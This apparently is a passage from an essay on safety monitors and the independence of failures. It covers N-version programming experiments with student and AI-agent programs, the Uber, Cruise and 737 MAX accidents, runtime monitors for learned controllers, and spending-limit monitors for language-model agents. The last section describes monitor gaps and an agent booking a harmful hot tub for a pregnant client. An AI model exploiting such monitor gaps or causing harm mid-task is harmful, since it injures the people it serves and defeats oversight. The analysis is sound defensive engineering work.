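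### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence concerns N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the machine follows the majority. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

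Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. In one of the subtler shared mistakes, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision.

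Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom process. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics preferred, which also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

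*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* also covers 20 programs and reports more favourable results. Fewer than 12 percent of the 61 faults were correlated, and most of those were trivial faults that proper testing would catch. The two difficult shared faults came from ambiguities in the specification. These results are compatible with the earlier finding, because a few shared faults can cause most of the joint failures.

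In Knight and Leveson's data, a three-program vote lowered the average failure rate from about 700 to 40 per million. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 1 per million.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the agent or the programming language did not remove these shared failures. Many programs shared one geometric mistake, drawing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

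Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This drop overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one program caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures and the other 47 averaged about 173. At least one trio in twenty still failed on 419 inputs.

A harm predictor with its own encoder is like a second version of a program. It has its own weights but may share the planner's camera, definition of harm and hard cases. A pressure switch is more likely to fail at different times from the control system, because it solves a different, easier problem with its own sensor.

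### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her motion history each time the class changed. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object, although she was walking steadily across the road.

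The software detected the collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the braking it was permitted to use was already too weak to prevent the crash. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. The design did not allow hard braking when it could only reduce the impact, so after that second the car sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown.

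The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

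The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the safety operator, who was looking at a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. The software discarded an object's past motion when it changed the object's classification, and Uber had removed an independent layer of protection without fully replacing it. Neither problem came from too much separation. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the motion history and made Volvo's system available during automated driving, which shows that the two systems could be made to work together.

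### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. The main technical evidence is a root-cause analysis that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the consultancy Exponent and later filed with its California regulator.

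The car was meant to stay put after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over after a less serious one. Its collision software determined where the impact had occurred from the object's tracked position just before contact. The lidar sensors that supplied this track detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but an error in its map led it to treat that position as unacceptable.

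The car had other evidence of the danger. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them briefly without classifying or tracking them. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) writes that the car behaved as if it had forgotten a pedestrian it had tracked for more than half a minute. It began moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and Koopman argues that it should at least have waited for a remote operator's approval.

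The car moved because the system had the wrong position for the pedestrian, not because it lost the label "pedestrian". Exponent points out that the collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so the intermittent classification did not affect its response. The harm judgement had access to the perception system but was based on a short, poor extract from it.

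Almost five seconds before the impact, the car's predictions for the other vehicle and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. The software didn't account for that possibility because it checked only for collisions involving the car itself, so its harm estimate did not use this information from its world model.

The car stopped after detecting that its wheels were turning at different speeds because the woman's body was resisting its movement. That check was designed to detect vehicle faults and did not need a camera or object tracker. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. This simple, separate signal limited the harm, but it came several seconds late.

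Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision. *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), the US road safety regulator NHTSA's report closing its investigation, quotes Cruise as saying that the updated software would have kept the car stationary. If so, the existing sensors were sufficient, and the fault was in how the software used them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the aircraft's nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Indonesian investigators found that on Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the active sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to counter it, and all 189 people on board died. A false reading also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which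 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people.

MCAS shows what can happen when a protective function has a lot of authority and too little information, although it was not a safety monitor in the Simplex sense. It did not receive data from a second sensor that could have exposed the false reading. The danger came from a false alarm rather than a missed hazard. False alarms are more dangerous in an aircraft than in a delivery robot, because an unnecessary dive may cause a crash, while unnecessary braking usually just causes a delay.

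Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also limits how often MCAS can act. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so disabling MCAS works only because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A machine that can't operate safely without its protective function needs a third sensor or some other way to tell which reading is right.

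### Monitors for learned controllers

Engineers increasingly want to put monitors like these around neural networks. One approach uses a barrier certificate, a function of the machine's state that separates safe states from unsafe ones. The function must satisfy a condition that prevents the controller from moving the machine from a safe state to an unsafe one. Writing such a function by hand is hard for a complex machine, so researchers train a network to produce it, but that network may be wrong in places.

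*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) adds a monitor that collects evidence against the certificate while the machine runs. If the certificate is valid, the chance of any alarm during an episode is at most α. The monitor has to account for repeated checking because an ordinary test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, run at 100 steps on independent data, would almost certainly raise at least one false alarm.

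Engineers can also make early false alarms less likely. In an episode of K steps, the probability of a false alarm by step t is at most

α × a^(−(K − t)),

where a is a setting of at least 1. With α = 0.05, K = 100 and a = 1.02, the limit is 1.9 percent by step 50 and reaches 5 percent only at the end. The price is a higher threshold early in the episode, so an invalid certificate needs stronger evidence to trigger an alarm then.

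The method was tried on three control systems and on a robot policy that turns images and written instructions into actions, where an alarm could trigger an intervention. The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, whereas the calibrated robot filters limit missed harm. At α = 0.05, a robot that makes 200 deliveries a day could still average up to ten false alarms a day. Evidence takes time to build up, so if a certificate is wrong only when a child stands behind the door, the monitor might not raise an alarm before the collision.

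### Harms without a physical boundary

Proving that a simple monitor will keep a machine safe requires a measurable limit, a bound on how fast the machine can approach it, and a safe fallback. Pressure in a tank and distance to a wall usually meet these conditions. But the conditions can easily fail even for physical harm, as the Cruise crash shows. Pulling over at low speed would have satisfied most limits on speed and distance to other vehicles, and it was dangerous only because someone was under the car.

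Many harms that a language-model agent can cause have no such limit. When the agent booked a hot tub for a pregnant client, nothing about the booking itself was unusual, and the harm depended on a fact from another page. Engineers could verify a monitor that blocks every hot-tub booking, but it would also block harmless ones. To block only the harmful ones, the monitor would need information about the client and about the effects of heat in pregnancy, which would make it too complex to verify in the same way.

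Engineers can verify a limit that stands in for harm. Suppose a monitor outside the agent allows payments of at most $100 each and 20 payments a day. If the agent has no other way to pay, it can't spend more than $2,000 a day, however badly it misjudges a situation or cleverly it words its requests. The proof doesn't depend on a world model or the agent's own harm estimate. But the limit covers only the amount of money, so the monitor would allow a $50 payment to a fraudster.

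Refusing a payment can be unsafe, for example when it is for urgently needed medicine. For harms without a physical boundary, a verified monitor can limit some kinds of damage, but judging individual actions within that limit still requires knowledge of the world.
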